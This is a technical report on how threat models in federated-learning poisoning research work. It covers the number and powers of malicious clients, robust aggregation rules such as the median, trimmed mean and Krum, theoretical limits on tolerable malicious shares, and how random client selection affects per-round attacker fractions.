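# Threat models in research on poisoning attacks against federated learning: how the number and powers of malicious clients shape what a result means

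## What does a threat model for federated learning have to say?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with many separate owners, called clients, which may be phones, sensors, banks or hospitals. Each client trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to a central server, which combines the changes to update the shared model. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) list Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and the credit-risk models of the Chinese bank WeBank among the uses of federated learning.

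Because the raw data never leave the client, the server cannot check them. An attacker who controls a client can therefore train on false data, or skip the training and send arbitrary numbers, and so corrupt the shared model. Researchers call this poisoning. The damage depends on the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, and how many clients the attacker controls. Published threat models differ a good deal. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a survey, gives inconsistent attack settings as one reason the field's methods are hard to assess.

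### One training round

Training runs in rounds, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a typical round into five steps. The server first selects some clients; a phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients then download the current model, a long list of numbers called parameters, θ. Each client k trains the model further on its own data, which gives a slightly different list, θₖ, and sends back the difference, Δₖ = θₖ − θ, called its update. In the fourth step the server combines the round's updates into a single update, Δ, using a formula called an aggregation rule. Finally it computes the new shared model, θ + ηΔ, where η is a step size chosen by the operator. If η is 1 and the rule is a plain average, the new model is the average of the clients' models.

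The first step differs greatly between the two main kinds of federated learning. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or sensors. Avent and colleagues give a typical population of a million to ten billion devices. The server typically selects between 50 and 5,000 of them per round, and training runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. A given phone will probably take part at most once in training a model, and 5 percent or more of the selected phones drop out before they finish. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations, typically between 2 and 100 of them. They are almost always available, and normally all of them take part in every round.

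In this report, N is the total number of clients, and n is the number the server selects in a round. M is the total number of malicious clients, and m is the number of them selected in that round. The population fraction is M/N, and the per-round fraction is m/n. These are equal when every client participates in every round, as in cross-silo learning. If one of twenty hospitals is compromised, for example, it makes up 5 percent of the clients in every round. When the server samples from ten million phones, a single compromised phone is absent from nearly every round. Papers use these letters differently. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018), for instance, uses m for the total number of machines and n for the number of data points on each.

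### How the server combines the updates

The simplest aggregation rule is to average the clients' updates, often giving more weight to clients that hold more data. Shejwalkar and colleagues reported in 2021 that averaging was the only rule in practical use. The alternatives, called robust rules, are meant to limit the effect of a few bad updates.

The coordinate-wise median treats each parameter separately. It sorts the values the clients sent for that parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones if the number of values is even.

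The trimmed mean also works parameter by parameter. It drops the m largest and the m smallest values and averages the rest.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) introduced Krum, which compares whole updates. For each update, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − m − 2 nearest updates. It keeps only the update with the smallest total. Multi-Krum repeats this selection several times, removing the chosen update from the pool each time, and then averages the chosen updates.

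Norm bounding limits the length, or norm, of an update without changing its direction. If an update is longer than a threshold, the server shrinks it to the threshold, then averages as usual.

The trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum require the operator to supply the number of malicious clients in the round. The median, the average and norm bounding don't need this number, although norm bounding needs a sensible threshold. An upper limit is enough for the trimmed mean, as Yin and colleagues point out, but a limit set far too high weakens their guarantee on the model's error.

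Suppose that ten clients train a model with a single parameter. Nine honest clients each send the update 1, and one malicious client sends −99. The average is (9 − 99)/10 = −9, so the malicious client has reversed the direction of training and made the step nine times as long. The median is still 1. The malicious client can force the average to any value u by sending 10u − 9. Blanchard and colleagues proved more generally that a single malicious client can dictate the result of any rule that adds up the updates with fixed non-zero weights. The attacker must know what the others send to hit an exact value, but can ruin the model without that knowledge by sending a very large number.

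If six of the ten clients are malicious and all send −99, the sorted values are six −99s followed by four 1s. The two middle values are both −99, so the median is −99, which is worse than the average of −59. The table gives the result of every rule in both cases, for an operator who expects one malicious client.

| Aggregation rule | Needs the number of malicious clients? | Result with one of ten malicious | Result with six of ten malicious |
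|---|---|---|---|
| Average | No | −9 | −59 |
| Coordinate-wise median | No | 1 | −99 |
| Trimmed mean | Yes | 1 | −61.5 |
| Krum | Yes | 1 | −99 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging two updates | Yes | 1 | −99 |
| Norm bounding, threshold 1 | No | 0.8 | −0.2 |

A wrong guess about the number of malicious clients can do harm well before the attacker has a majority. If two clients are malicious and the operator expects one, the trimmed mean drops one −99, keeps the other and returns −11.5. Krum's guarantee requires 2m + 2 < n, so with ten clients it allows at most three malicious ones. No rule that looks for the behaviour of the majority can work once the attacker controls the majority. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) states this limit as an assumption of its own defence.

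The example favors the robust rules because the nine honest clients agree perfectly. Real clients hold different data and send different updates, a property called heterogeneity. If the honest updates were the numbers from 1 to 9, their median would be 5, and adding the same −99 would lower it to 4.5. The shift is small, but an attacker may be able to repeat it in every round. A malicious update within the range of the honest ones is also much harder to detect than −99.

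### The parts of a threat model

The first part of a threat model is the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor attack is meant to cause errors on inputs that the attacker has chosen or marked, while the model works normally on everything else. Avent and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, mention a text model that suggests a particular restaurant after the words "my favorite restaurant is". The two categories can overlap, since an attack on a feature that occurs in every test input amounts to an untargeted one. Researchers disagree about which goal is more worrying. Sun and colleagues regard untargeted attacks as easier to detect, because overall performance drops. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply, in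 effect, that a provider whose model reaches 80 percent accuracy may never learn that it could have reached 85 percent.

A threat model also needs to state how many clients are malicious. If it gives a percentage, the reader needs to know whether that is a fraction of the population or of the clients in each round, and how large N and n are. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) reports that attack papers often assume 20 to 50 percent, and describes such shares as unrealistic. The threat model should also specify whether the malicious clients are compromised, meaning genuine participants with real data that the attacker has taken over, or fake, meaning clients that the attacker has created and that hold no genuine data. The difference affects the cost of the attack and also the attacker's knowledge, since an attacker with real data can run the honest training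 on it to estimate what honest updates look like.

An attacker may know about at least three things, and a paper can assume extensive knowledge of one and little of another. The first is the shared model. Every selected client receives it, so attackers usually know its parameters, though someone who controls a single phone sees only the version from the round in which that phone took part. An attacker who only feeds false data to a device may never see the model.

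The second is what the honest clients hold or send. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker see all the honest updates unless otherwise stated. In *FLAegis* (2025), malicious clients may see one another's updates but no honest ones. *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy* (2025), which studies clients that add random noise to their reports for privacy, considers three levels of knowledge. The strongest attacker intercepts the honest clients' reports on their way to the server, a weaker one knows only how many honest clients there are, and the weakest does not know that number either.

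The third object is the aggregation rule. Khan and colleagues assume that the attacker knows it, as most work on defences does, and Sun and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker knows the exact threshold used in their norm bounding. The attacker in *XFED* (2026) knows neither the rule nor any other client's updates, and uses only the data and code on its own device and the shared models it receives.

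Access describes what the attacker can alter. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the client's training data, for example by swapping labels, and the training software runs as intended. In model poisoning, the attacker directly chooses the update that the client sends, which normally means breaking into the device. Data poisoning always ends in an altered update, so model poisoning can achieve anything that data poisoning can. The reverse does not hold in general. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the larger of two numbers. Its slope with respect to either number is always 0 or 1, so no false data can produce a slope of 50, but a model-poisoning attacker can write 50 into the update. Avent and colleagues conjectured that model poisoning is provably stronger, but knew of no formal proof.

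Timing covers when and how often the attacker acts. Shejwalkar and colleagues separate offline attacks, in which the attacker poisons the clients once before training starts, from online attacks, in which the attacker adapts the poison during training. The stage of training can matter too. Sun and colleagues study an attack that tries to replace the whole shared model in one round. It relies on honest updates being small, as they are once the model has nearly converged.

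Collusion between malicious clients is easy to overlook, but it can determine whether a defence works. One rule picks the update with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues show that it withstands one malicious client but fails against two that collude. One of them sends an extreme value, which drags the average of all the updates far from the honest ones. The other sends that average, and the rule selects it because the average is the point with the smallest such sum. For this reason, Krum counts only the distances from each update to its nearest neighbours. Avent and colleagues distinguish collusion within a round from collusion across rounds, in which earlier participants help later ones. The malicious clients in *XFED* do not communicate at all.

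Papers often use the word "Byzantine" to cover several of these parts at once, but the powers it covers vary, so a threat model still has to list them. The term comes from distributed computing, where a Byzantine machine may send any message. Blanchard and colleagues add that their Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see all the other updates and cooperate. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* also calls its setting the standard Byzantine one, but its list of powers is shorter. Its malicious clients may coordinate and may know the current shared model, but the paper does not mention them seeing honest updates.

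Finally, a threat model has to specify whether the server is honest and what information it has. Studies of malicious clients normally assume an honest server, but their other assumptions about it vary. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum require access to each individual update, which secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result, prevents. Some defences give the server its own small clean dataset to compare updates against. Others need a record of each client's past behaviour; Khan and colleagues note that such defences do not fit cross-device learning, where the server does not select the same client in every round. The operator may also know the exact number of malicious clients, only an upper limit, or neither.

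### Measuring the damage

The usual measure for untargeted attacks is attack impact, which is the model's accuracy without the attack minus its accuracy with the attack, in percentage points. Yin and colleagues trained models to recognise handwritten digits while 5 percent of the machines replaced every label y with 9 − y. With averaging, the attack lowered one model's final accuracy from 88.0 to 76.8 percent, an attack impact of 11.2 points. The attacked model finished at 87.2 percent when the median replaced the average.

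Those figures are final accuracies. Shejwalkar and colleagues instead use peak accuracy, the highest value the model reaches in any round, both with and without the attack. The choice can change how damaging an attack appears. For example, if a model reaches 85 percent and stays there without an attack, but under attack climbs to 80 percent halfway through training and then falls to 40, the attack impact is 5 points by peak accuracy and 45 by final accuracy. Peak accuracy suits an operator who tests every version of the model and keeps the best one. If the operator deploys the last version instead, final accuracy is the better measure.

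The accuracy without the attack also depends on the aggregation rule. With 1,000 clients on CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, Shejwalkar and colleagues measured 86.6 percent for the average, 84.2 for the median and only 46.9 for Krum. A model trained with Krum could therefore show an attack impact near zero and still be very poor. Attack impact is not very informative for backdoor attacks, since a successful backdoor leaves general accuracy almost unchanged. Researchers instead report how often the model gives the attacker's answer on the chosen inputs.

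### Two threat models with 10 percent malicious clients

A paper could truthfully summarise either of the following invented cases as "10 percent malicious clients".

In the first example, fifty hospitals train a model to read scans, and all fifty take part in every round. An attacker controls five of them and wants to lower the model's accuracy on all scans. The attacker knows the shared model, sees every honest update and knows that the server uses the trimmed mean to combine updates. In each round, the five hospitals agree on which updates to send instead of computing them by training. The server receives every update separately, and its operator knows that five are malicious.

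In the second scenario, ten million phones train a keyboard model, and the server selects a thousand of them per round. One million of the phones are fake clients created by an attacker who wants the keyboard to suggest one restaurant after a certain phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker cannot see the shared model or the honest updates and does not know the aggregation rule. Before training starts, the attacker fills the fake clients with invented messages, then lets the genuine training software run unmodified. The phones do not communicate with one another. The server receives only the sum of each round's updates, and its operator does not know how many of the thousand selected phones are malicious in any given round, since the number varies.

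## Why do so many papers assume that 20 to 50 percent of clients are malicious?

The upper end of this range comes from a mathematical limit. If half or more of the clients are malicious, no aggregation rule that works from the updates alone can protect the model, so theorists look for guarantees that hold for any share below one half. Experimenters use 20 percent, which has no special mathematical significance, mostly because it is convenient and earlier experimenters used it.

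### From generals to training rounds

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) uses a story about generals to study computer systems in which faulty parts send conflicting information to different places. The generals are camped around an enemy city and must agree on a battle plan, communicating only by messenger, but some of them may be traitors who try to confuse the rest. If the messages are spoken, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group, so a single traitor can defeat two loyal generals. They can agree despite any number of traitors if they use written messages that nobody can forge.

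Lamport later wrote that he published "The Byzantine Generals Problem" mainly to give the problem its new name. "Byzantine" came to describe arbitrary faults in general. An engineer who plans for such faults doesn't have to predict how a part will fail, because a system that can tolerate a malicious part can also tolerate one that crashes or has a bug.

Blanchard and colleagues applied this way of thinking to machine learning in 2017 with Krum. They had in mind training jobs spread over many processors, such as the 16,000 that Google reportedly used for an image classifier in 2012. *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), the conference version of the work, lists software bugs, network delays and biased local datasets as causes of failure, alongside attackers.

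Krum's designers assume a reliable server. A treacherous general can tell one colleague to attack and another to retreat, but a malicious client sends one update to one honest server, which then sends the same model to everyone. The clients never have to reach agreement, so the two-thirds requirement does not apply. Krum's condition, 2m + 2 < n, allows 48 malicious clients out of 100, and *Brief Announcement*, a shorter paper by the same researchers, describes Krum as tolerating, asymptotically, up to half of the workers.

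A year later, Yin and colleagues made the link to federated learning explicit. They argued that phones and personal computers are less predictable than ordinary worker machines and more exposed to coordinated attacks. Their trimmed mean sorts the values and can discard any share below one half from each end.

These proofs depend on more than the number of malicious clients. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that every honest update is an independent, unbiased estimate of the same correct update. The typical error of an honest update, multiplied by a factor η that depends on n and m, must be smaller than the length of the correct update. With 100 clients, their formula gives an η of about 14 for one malicious client, 36 for 20 and 346 for 48. Krum's guarantee therefore holds with 48 malicious clients only if the honest clients agree almost perfectly, with a typical error below about 0.3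 percent of the correct update's length.

### Why no rule works at one half

Suppose ten clients train a model with a single parameter. The first five send the update 1 and the last five send −1. Either the first five are honest and the correct answer is 1, or the last five are honest and it is −1. The server receives the same ten numbers in both cases, so any formula returns the same result. If that result is 1, it is off by 2 in the second case. The safest choice, 0, is off by 1 in both. With updates of 1,000 and −1,000, 0 is still the safest choice but is off by 1,000, and the error grows without limit as the updates get larger.

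Choosing between the two groups at random doesn't help, because the odds are the same whichever group is malicious. Further rounds of training don't help either, because each group can keep behaving exactly as honest clients with its data would. If more than half of the clients are malicious, the surplus can copy the honest ones.

The malicious clients in this argument only need to run the genuine training software on false data, so the limit applies to both data poisoning and arbitrary updates. The argument assumes that the server has no information except the updates. A server with a small clean dataset could test which group's updates improve the model, and an operator who knew that three particular hospitals were honest could favor their updates.

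One half is therefore an upper limit on the share of malicious clients that a defence of this kind could tolerate. It doesn't indicate how many clients an attacker is likely to control. The limit applies to each round separately, and if clients are selected at random, a malicious minority of the population can become a majority in some rounds. Most of the theory avoids this complication by having every client take part in every round, as Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*. The results below also assume full participation.

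### The error that remains below one half

Even with an honest majority, the server cannot recover the honest average exactly. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, introduced a definition that measures how close a given rule comes. Let x₁ to xₙ be the updates and F the rule's result. For any group S of n − m clients, let x̄ be the average of that group's updates. The rule is robust with coefficient κ if, whatever the updates and whichever group S one picks,

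‖F − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the clients i in S).

The left side is the squared distance between the result and the group's average. The average on the right is the variance of the group's updates, which measures how much they differ. The inequality has to hold for every group of n − m clients because the server can't identify the honest group. A small κ means the rule stays close to the honest average. If all honest clients send the same update, the rule has to return exactly that update.

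No rule can have a κ below m/(n − 2m). To see why, suppose that two of ten clients are malicious, and that eight clients send 0 while two send 1. If the two that sent 1 are malicious, the honest updates are all 0 and the rule has to return 0. But the malicious clients may instead be two of those that sent 0, and the rule still returns 0 because it receives the same updates. The honest updates are then six 0s and two 1s, with an average of 0.25 and a variance of 0.1875. The squared error is 0.0625, or one-third of the variance, which equals m/(n − 2m) = 2/6. The error arises because the rule has to ignore the two clients that sent 1, even when they are honest clients with unusual data.

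The table applies the formulas of Allouah and colleagues to 100 clients. The figures for the three rules leave out constant factors, so they show how quickly each rule gets worse but do not rank the rules precisely.

| κ, with 100 clients | 1 malicious | 10 malicious | 20 malicious | 40 malicious | 49 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 2 | 24.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 6 | 625 |
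| Krum | 1.01 | 1.13 | 1.33 | 3 | 25.5 |
| Median | 1.02 | 1.27 | 1.78 | 9 | 650 |

A malicious share below one half can mean very different situations. The lowest possible κ is about 74 times as large with 49 malicious clients as with 20. Krum and the median keep a κ of about 1 even when almost no clients are malicious, since a single update or a middle value can lie far from the average of varied updates. This fits the low accuracy that Shejwalkar and colleagues measured for Krum without any attack. To address this, Allouah and colleagues propose nearest neighbour mixing, in which the server first replaces each update with the average of the n − m updates closest to it, including itself. Applying Krum or the median to these averages reduces κ to the order of m/n.

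The effect of κ on the final model depends on how much the honest clients' updates differ. Let G² be an upper limit on the variance of these updates at any stage of training, when each client computes its update from all its data. Allouah and colleagues judge the final model by the squared slope of the honest clients' average loss, which is zero when no small change to the parameters would improve the model. With a robust rule, this quantity is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks towards zero as training continues. An earlier theorem, which they cite, shows that no algorithm can guarantee an error of a smaller order than (m/n)G². More training does not remove this error, which disappears only if there are no malicious clients or if the honest clients all compute the same update.

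Some heterogeneity remains even when all clients draw their data from the same source, because each client holds a finite sample. For this case Yin and colleagues showed that, at least on a well-behaved class of problems, no method can push the error in the parameters below the order of

(1/√s) × (m/n + 1/√n),

where s is the number of data points per client. The 1/√n comes from ordinary sampling error and the m/n from the attack. With 100 clients, 1/√n is 0.1, so 10 percent malicious clients contribute about as much error as the sampling does. With 10,000 clients, 1 percent is enough to match it. Recruiting more honest clients of the same kind reduces the sampling error, but it reduces the attack's contribution only in so far as it lowers the malicious share. Giving every client more data reduces both.

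### When honest clients differ too much

A fixed limit G² on the disagreement between honest clients' gradients is often unrealistic. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which two honest clients, each with one data point, fit a straight line with a single parameter θ. The gradient of the loss is θ for the first client and 0 for the second, so the variance is θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ moves away from zero.

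They therefore let the disagreement grow with the average honest slope, g. The variance of the honest slopes may be as large as G² + B²‖g‖². G describes the disagreement that remains at the best model, and B describes how fast it grows as the model moves away. In the example, g is θ/2, so G is 0 and B is 1.

With this description of heterogeneity, the malicious share that any algorithm can tolerate falls from one half to 1/(2 + B²). The limit is one-third when B² is 1. When B² is 3, it is one-fifth, and no algorithm can tolerate even the conventional 20 percent.

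In their proof, Allouah and colleagues divide the clients into three groups. One group of m clients pulls the model strongly towards a point z, another group of m pulls it just as strongly towards 0, and the remaining n − 2m clients pull it very weakly towards 0. Either strong group could be the malicious one. The weak group is honest in both cases, but it contributes so little that the two strong groups are effectively tied. The larger B is, the weaker this group may be compared with the others. Once m/n reaches 1/(2 + B²), its pull can be weak enough, and z distant enough, for the error to grow without limit.

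Below the limit, the unavoidable error is proportional to G² × m/(n − (2 + B²)m). The heterogeneity measured by B² increases this error more when a larger share of clients is malicious. With 20 percent malicious clients, raising B² from 0 to 2 increases the fraction in the formula from 1/3 to 1, which triples the error. With 10 percent, the same change increases the fraction only from 0.125 to about 0.17.

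In an experiment in the same paper, aggregation rules failed with well under half of the clients malicious. Ten honest clients trained a simple classifier of handwritten digits, each holding examples of only one digit, and the researchers added between one and nine malicious clients that reversed the sign of their updates. They tested four rules, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, each after nearest neighbour mixing. All four failed once the malicious share exceeded one-quarter, which happens when the fourth malicious client is added. The formula gives one-quarter when B² is 2. Allouah and colleagues say that B is hard to determine in practice and estimate it only roughly, so the experiment is consistent with the theorem but does not test it precisely.

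### Where 20 percent comes from

None of these results determines what share of clients should be malicious in an experiment. Khan and colleagues say they kept to 20 percent because it is a common benchmark and makes their results comparable with those of earlier papers. Their simulations have 20 malicious clients out of 100 for most of their image datasets, and 60 out of 300 for a collection of handwritten characters. All 300 clients take part in every round, because one of the defences they test was designed for full participation.

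The small size of such simulations also favours large percentages. With 50 clients, the smallest possible malicious share is 2 percent. Simulating a share of one in 10,000 takes at least 10,000 clients, and if they all participate, the researcher has to train every one of them in every round. A larger share also tends to cause a visible loss of accuracy, and without one it is difficult to tell which of two attacks is stronger or which of two defences works better. Khan and colleagues don't give these two reasons for their 20 percent, but both reasons follow from how the experiments work.

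Many papers on defences study small systems. Of the 50 that Khan and colleagues surveyed, only 24 percent used a cross-device setting. This helps explain the high percentages, because even a few compromised members form a large share of a group of 25 organisations, but the same percentages aren't suitable for a population of millions of phones.

Recent papers still assume large shares of malicious clients, sometimes larger than earlier papers did. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, a 2026 paper on detecting bad updates by how they respond to data compression, reports tests with 9 malicious clients out of 25, or 36 percent. It restricts its main tests to clients whose data come from the same distribution. By the formula 1/(2 + B²), no rule can guarantee robustness against 36 percent malicious clients once B² is above about 0.8, so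 the result may not carry over to clients with strongly differing data.

A high percentage can still be a reasonable stress test for a defence. A guarantee against up to 20 malicious clients also covers five, since an attacker who controls 20 can let 15 of them behave honestly. This reasoning doesn't apply to attacks, because an attack that ruins a model when 20 percent of clients are malicious may achieve nothing when only 0.1 percent are.

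### The case for defending against arbitrary updates

Critics of the Byzantine assumption object to the powers it gives malicious clients as well as to the percentages. An ordinary client cannot see what all the others send, and supplying false data is much easier than supplying arbitrary updates. If data poisoning is the realistic threat, protection against all-powerful clients might seem excessive.

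*An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows that the two attacks are equally harmful in some systems. Its theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which every user has a personal model and all users share a global one. Training minimises the users' losses on their own data plus a penalty on the distance between each personal model and the global model. Each user sends the server only the gradient of this penalty with respect to the global model.

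The theorem requires each user's loss to be convex, which means roughly that it is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. The server must use a constant step size, and the penalty must take one of a few standard forms, such as the squared distance. The system must also satisfy local PAC* learning, which means that honest users who supply enough data obtain, with high probability, nearly the personal models they want, whatever data the other users supply. Finally, the malicious updates must converge to a fixed value.

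Under these conditions, an attacker can steer the global model to a given target with chosen updates if and only if the attacker can bring it as close as desired to that target with false data. The proof uses the fact that an honest user's update depends only on the global model and that user's personal model. Once the malicious updates have settled, the attacker can look for a personal model that would have produced the same update and invent data consistent with it, for instance by using that model to label random inputs. The learning condition ensures that the genuine software recovers the model from these data. The software then sends almost the same update as the original attack.

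This does not contradict the example by Shejwalkar and colleagues in which no false data could produce a slope of 50. The client in that example sends the slope of its model's own loss, whereas a client in the personalised system sends the slope of the penalty, which can take any value when the penalty is a squared distance.

Linear and logistic regression satisfy the theorem's learning condition, but the losses of neural networks are generally not convex. The theorem equates the final results of the two attacks, so it does not cover an attacker who keeps changing the updates in response to what happens during training. It also puts no limit on how much false data the attacker needs, although Farhadkhani and colleagues report that remarkably little was enough in their experiments. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) add in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that the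 theorem deals with distributed training without a robust aggregation rule, and that such training has no guarantee against malicious clients.

A second argument for the worst-case view does cover robust rules. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) asked whether a defence designed only for false data could do better than one designed for arbitrary updates. They proved that data poisoning alone can force an error of the order of (m/n)G²/μ, where μ describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They also proved that an algorithm combining the trimmed mean with momentum, which smooths each client's updates over time, achieves an error of the same order against arbitrary updates. A specialised defence could therefore improve on it by a constant factor at most.

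This is again because the server cannot tell an attacker from an unusual honest client. Suppose that 96 of 100 clients hold the value 0 and four hold the value 5, and that the server wants the honest average. If the four are malicious, the average is 0. If they are honest and four of the others are malicious, it is 20/96, or about 0.2. The server receives the same values in both cases, so it cannot be right in both, even though the attackers have only held data that an honest client might have held. The square of the gap between the two averages is about 0.04, which is roughly the malicious share multiplied by the variance of the honest values, which is close to 1 in the second case.

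The result applies when the loss is smooth and satisfies a condition somewhat weaker than strong convexity, m is below n/2, and heterogeneity is bounded. Farhadkhani and colleagues also compare how quickly training reaches this error under the two threats. The speeds match only when the loss curves about equally in all directions, though they conjecture that their result is the best possible more generally.

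The analysis also covers attackers who corrupt a few data points on every client instead of all the data on a few clients. If b of the s data points on each client are false, the added error is of the order of (b/s)σ²/μ, where σ² measures the variation within a single client's data. If 10 percent of all the data are false, the error is proportional to G², which measures the variation between clients, when the false data are concentrated on 10 percent of the clients, and to σ² when they are spread evenly. The concentrated attack is therefore worse when the data vary more between clients than within each client.

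### What orders of magnitude leave open

Two errors of the same order can still differ by a large constant factor. If one attack always does ten times as much damage as another, their damage is of the same order, even though the first might lower a model's accuracy by five percentage points and the second by half a point. The theorems also describe the worst case over a whole class of problems, and the lower limits come from constructed examples like the one with the values 0 and 5, so errors on real data may be much smaller. The error in the theorems is a loss or a squared slope, and neither has a fixed conversion into attack impact.

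The theoretical limits can also be too loose to be informative. Allouah and colleagues estimated the older limit, based on G² alone, for their digit classifier and found it too large to be useful. Their own limit did better on a small regression problem with 20 honest clients, where it followed the general shape of the measured errors. But once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious, it predicted a loss higher than that of the untrained model. Such theorems show how the worst case grows with m/n, but not whether 1 percent malicious clients would noticeably reduce a keyboard model's accuracy.

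Even if data poisoning and arbitrary updates do damage of the same order in training, the same may not hold on new data. Farhadkhani and colleagues' results concern how well the algorithm minimises the honest clients' loss. If every client draws fresh data in each round, this is the same as performance on new data. But clients usually reuse a fixed dataset, and a model can do well on that dataset and worse on other data. Boudou and colleagues note that, in experiments, arbitrary updates have repeatedly harmed performance on unseen data more than data poisoning has. They looked for a reason in stability, which measures how much the trained model's loss can change when one honest data point is replaced. A very unstable algorithm may depend on chance features of its training data.

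They studied a rule that averages the n − m updates closest to one another. Even false data make this rule less stable. Suppose three clients send 0, −1 and 0.99, and one of them may be malicious. The closest pair is 0 and 0.99, so the result is 0.495. If the first client, which is honest, changes one of its hundred data points and sends −0.01 instead, the closest pair becomes −0.01 and −1, and the result is −0.505, which reverses the direction of training.

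Clients that send arbitrary updates can exploit this sensitivity further. They can see from the honest updates that a data point has changed and switch attacks in response. They can also send larger updates than any data would produce, as long as the rule still selects them. A client that only poisons its data can do neither, because its updates come from data it chose before training began.

For convex losses with m malicious clients out of n, Boudou and colleagues proved that data poisoning adds instability of the order of m/(n − m). For arbitrary updates, they proved a lower bound of the order of √(m/(n − 2m)), but only when at least a third of the clients are malicious. They then constructed a problem in which the error on new data is proportional to the instability. In that problem, arbitrary updates cause at least (n − m)/√(m(n − 2m)) times as much error as any data poisoning, up to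 a constant factor. With 100 clients, this expression is about 2.1 for 40 malicious clients and 5.2 for 49. It becomes large only when nearly half the clients are malicious, so for a fixed share such as 40 percent, the theorem doesn't establish a difference in order of magnitude.

When less than one-third of clients are malicious, as would be more realistic, it is an open question how much more harm arbitrary updates can do than data poisoning. For m malicious clients out of n, Boudou and colleagues give an upper limit of the order of √(m/(n − m)) for arbitrary updates, but they have not proved that an attack can reach it. At 20 percent malicious clients, this limit is 0.5, compared with 0.25 for data poisoning. At 1 percent the figures are 0.1 and 0.01, so a tenfold difference is possible but unproven. In a small simulation with 15 clients, one to seven of them malicious, arbitrary updates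 did more harm than the worst data poisoning at every share tested, including those below one-third. The researchers could not tell whether the gap at low shares is a constant factor or grows as the share shrinks.

Their result also suggests a way to limit malicious clients. Each client could use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it, to show that it computed its update from a dataset it committed to before training. A malicious client could then attack only through data poisoning. The server would still need a robust aggregation rule, because the proof cannot show that the data are true.

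## How does random client selection change the malicious share?

Random selection leaves the average malicious share unchanged but makes it vary from round to round. If 10 percent of all clients are malicious, they make up 10 percent of the selected clients on average, but one round may include no malicious clients and another may have a malicious majority. A paper that reports "10 percent malicious clients" may mean the population fraction, M/N, or the per-round fraction, m/n. *Temporal Exposure to Byzantine Vulnerability Under Intermittent Participation in Federated Learning* (Maric and Abbas, 2026) points out that the guarantees of robust rules depend on the per-round fraction, because the server combines only the updates it receives in that round.

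### The chance of a malicious majority

If the server draws n different clients at random, the number of malicious ones follows what statisticians call the hypergeometric distribution. The probability of drawing exactly i of them is

P(m = i) = C(M, i) × C(N − M, n − i) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the selections that combine i malicious clients with n − i honest ones, and the denominator counts all possible selections.

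Suppose that ten of 100 clients are malicious and that the server selects ten clients per round. The formula then gives the following chances.

| Malicious clients among the ten selected | Chance in one round | Chance in at least one of 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 67% | nearly 100% |
| 3 or more | 6% | nearly 100% |
| 4 or more | 0.8% | nearly 100% |
| 5 or more | 0.07% | 49% |
| 6 or more | 0.003% | 3% |

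The probability that malicious clients make up half or more of a round is only about 0.0007. Over 1,000 independent rounds, the chance of at least one such round is 1 − (1 − 0.0007)^1000, or about 49 percent using the unrounded probability. In such a round, no rule that works from the updates alone can offer any guarantee. Maric and Abbas add that the model may still survive, depending on the attack, the spread of the honest updates and the state of training.

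The probability that random selection exceeds a defence's limit at least once during training is very sensitive to that limit. *FedVal* (Valadi, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) considers a server that selects 30 clients per round from a population that is 10 percent malicious, and a defence that withstands 40 percent malicious clients in a round. It concludes that an attacker would very probably break this limit within 25,000 rounds. However, it counts nine or more malicious clients as a breach, and nine of 30 is only 30 percent. By the paper's binomial formula, the probability of selecting nine or more at least once in 1,000 rounds is 87 percent. The probability of selecting 13 or more, which exceeds 40 percent, at least once in 25,000 rounds is only about 6 percent.

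The malicious fraction varies less from round to round when the server selects more clients. Maric and Abbas give its variance as approximately q(1 − q)/n, where q is the population fraction and n is the number of clients selected. With q at 10 percent, the typical deviation is about nine percentage points for ten clients and about one point for 1,000. In the earlier example of ten million phones, one million of them fake, about 95 percent of rounds would contain between 81 and 119 fake clients among the thousand selected, and a malicious majority would practically never occur. A simulation with 100 clients can therefore exaggerate the risk of a malicious majority in a large system with the same percentages.

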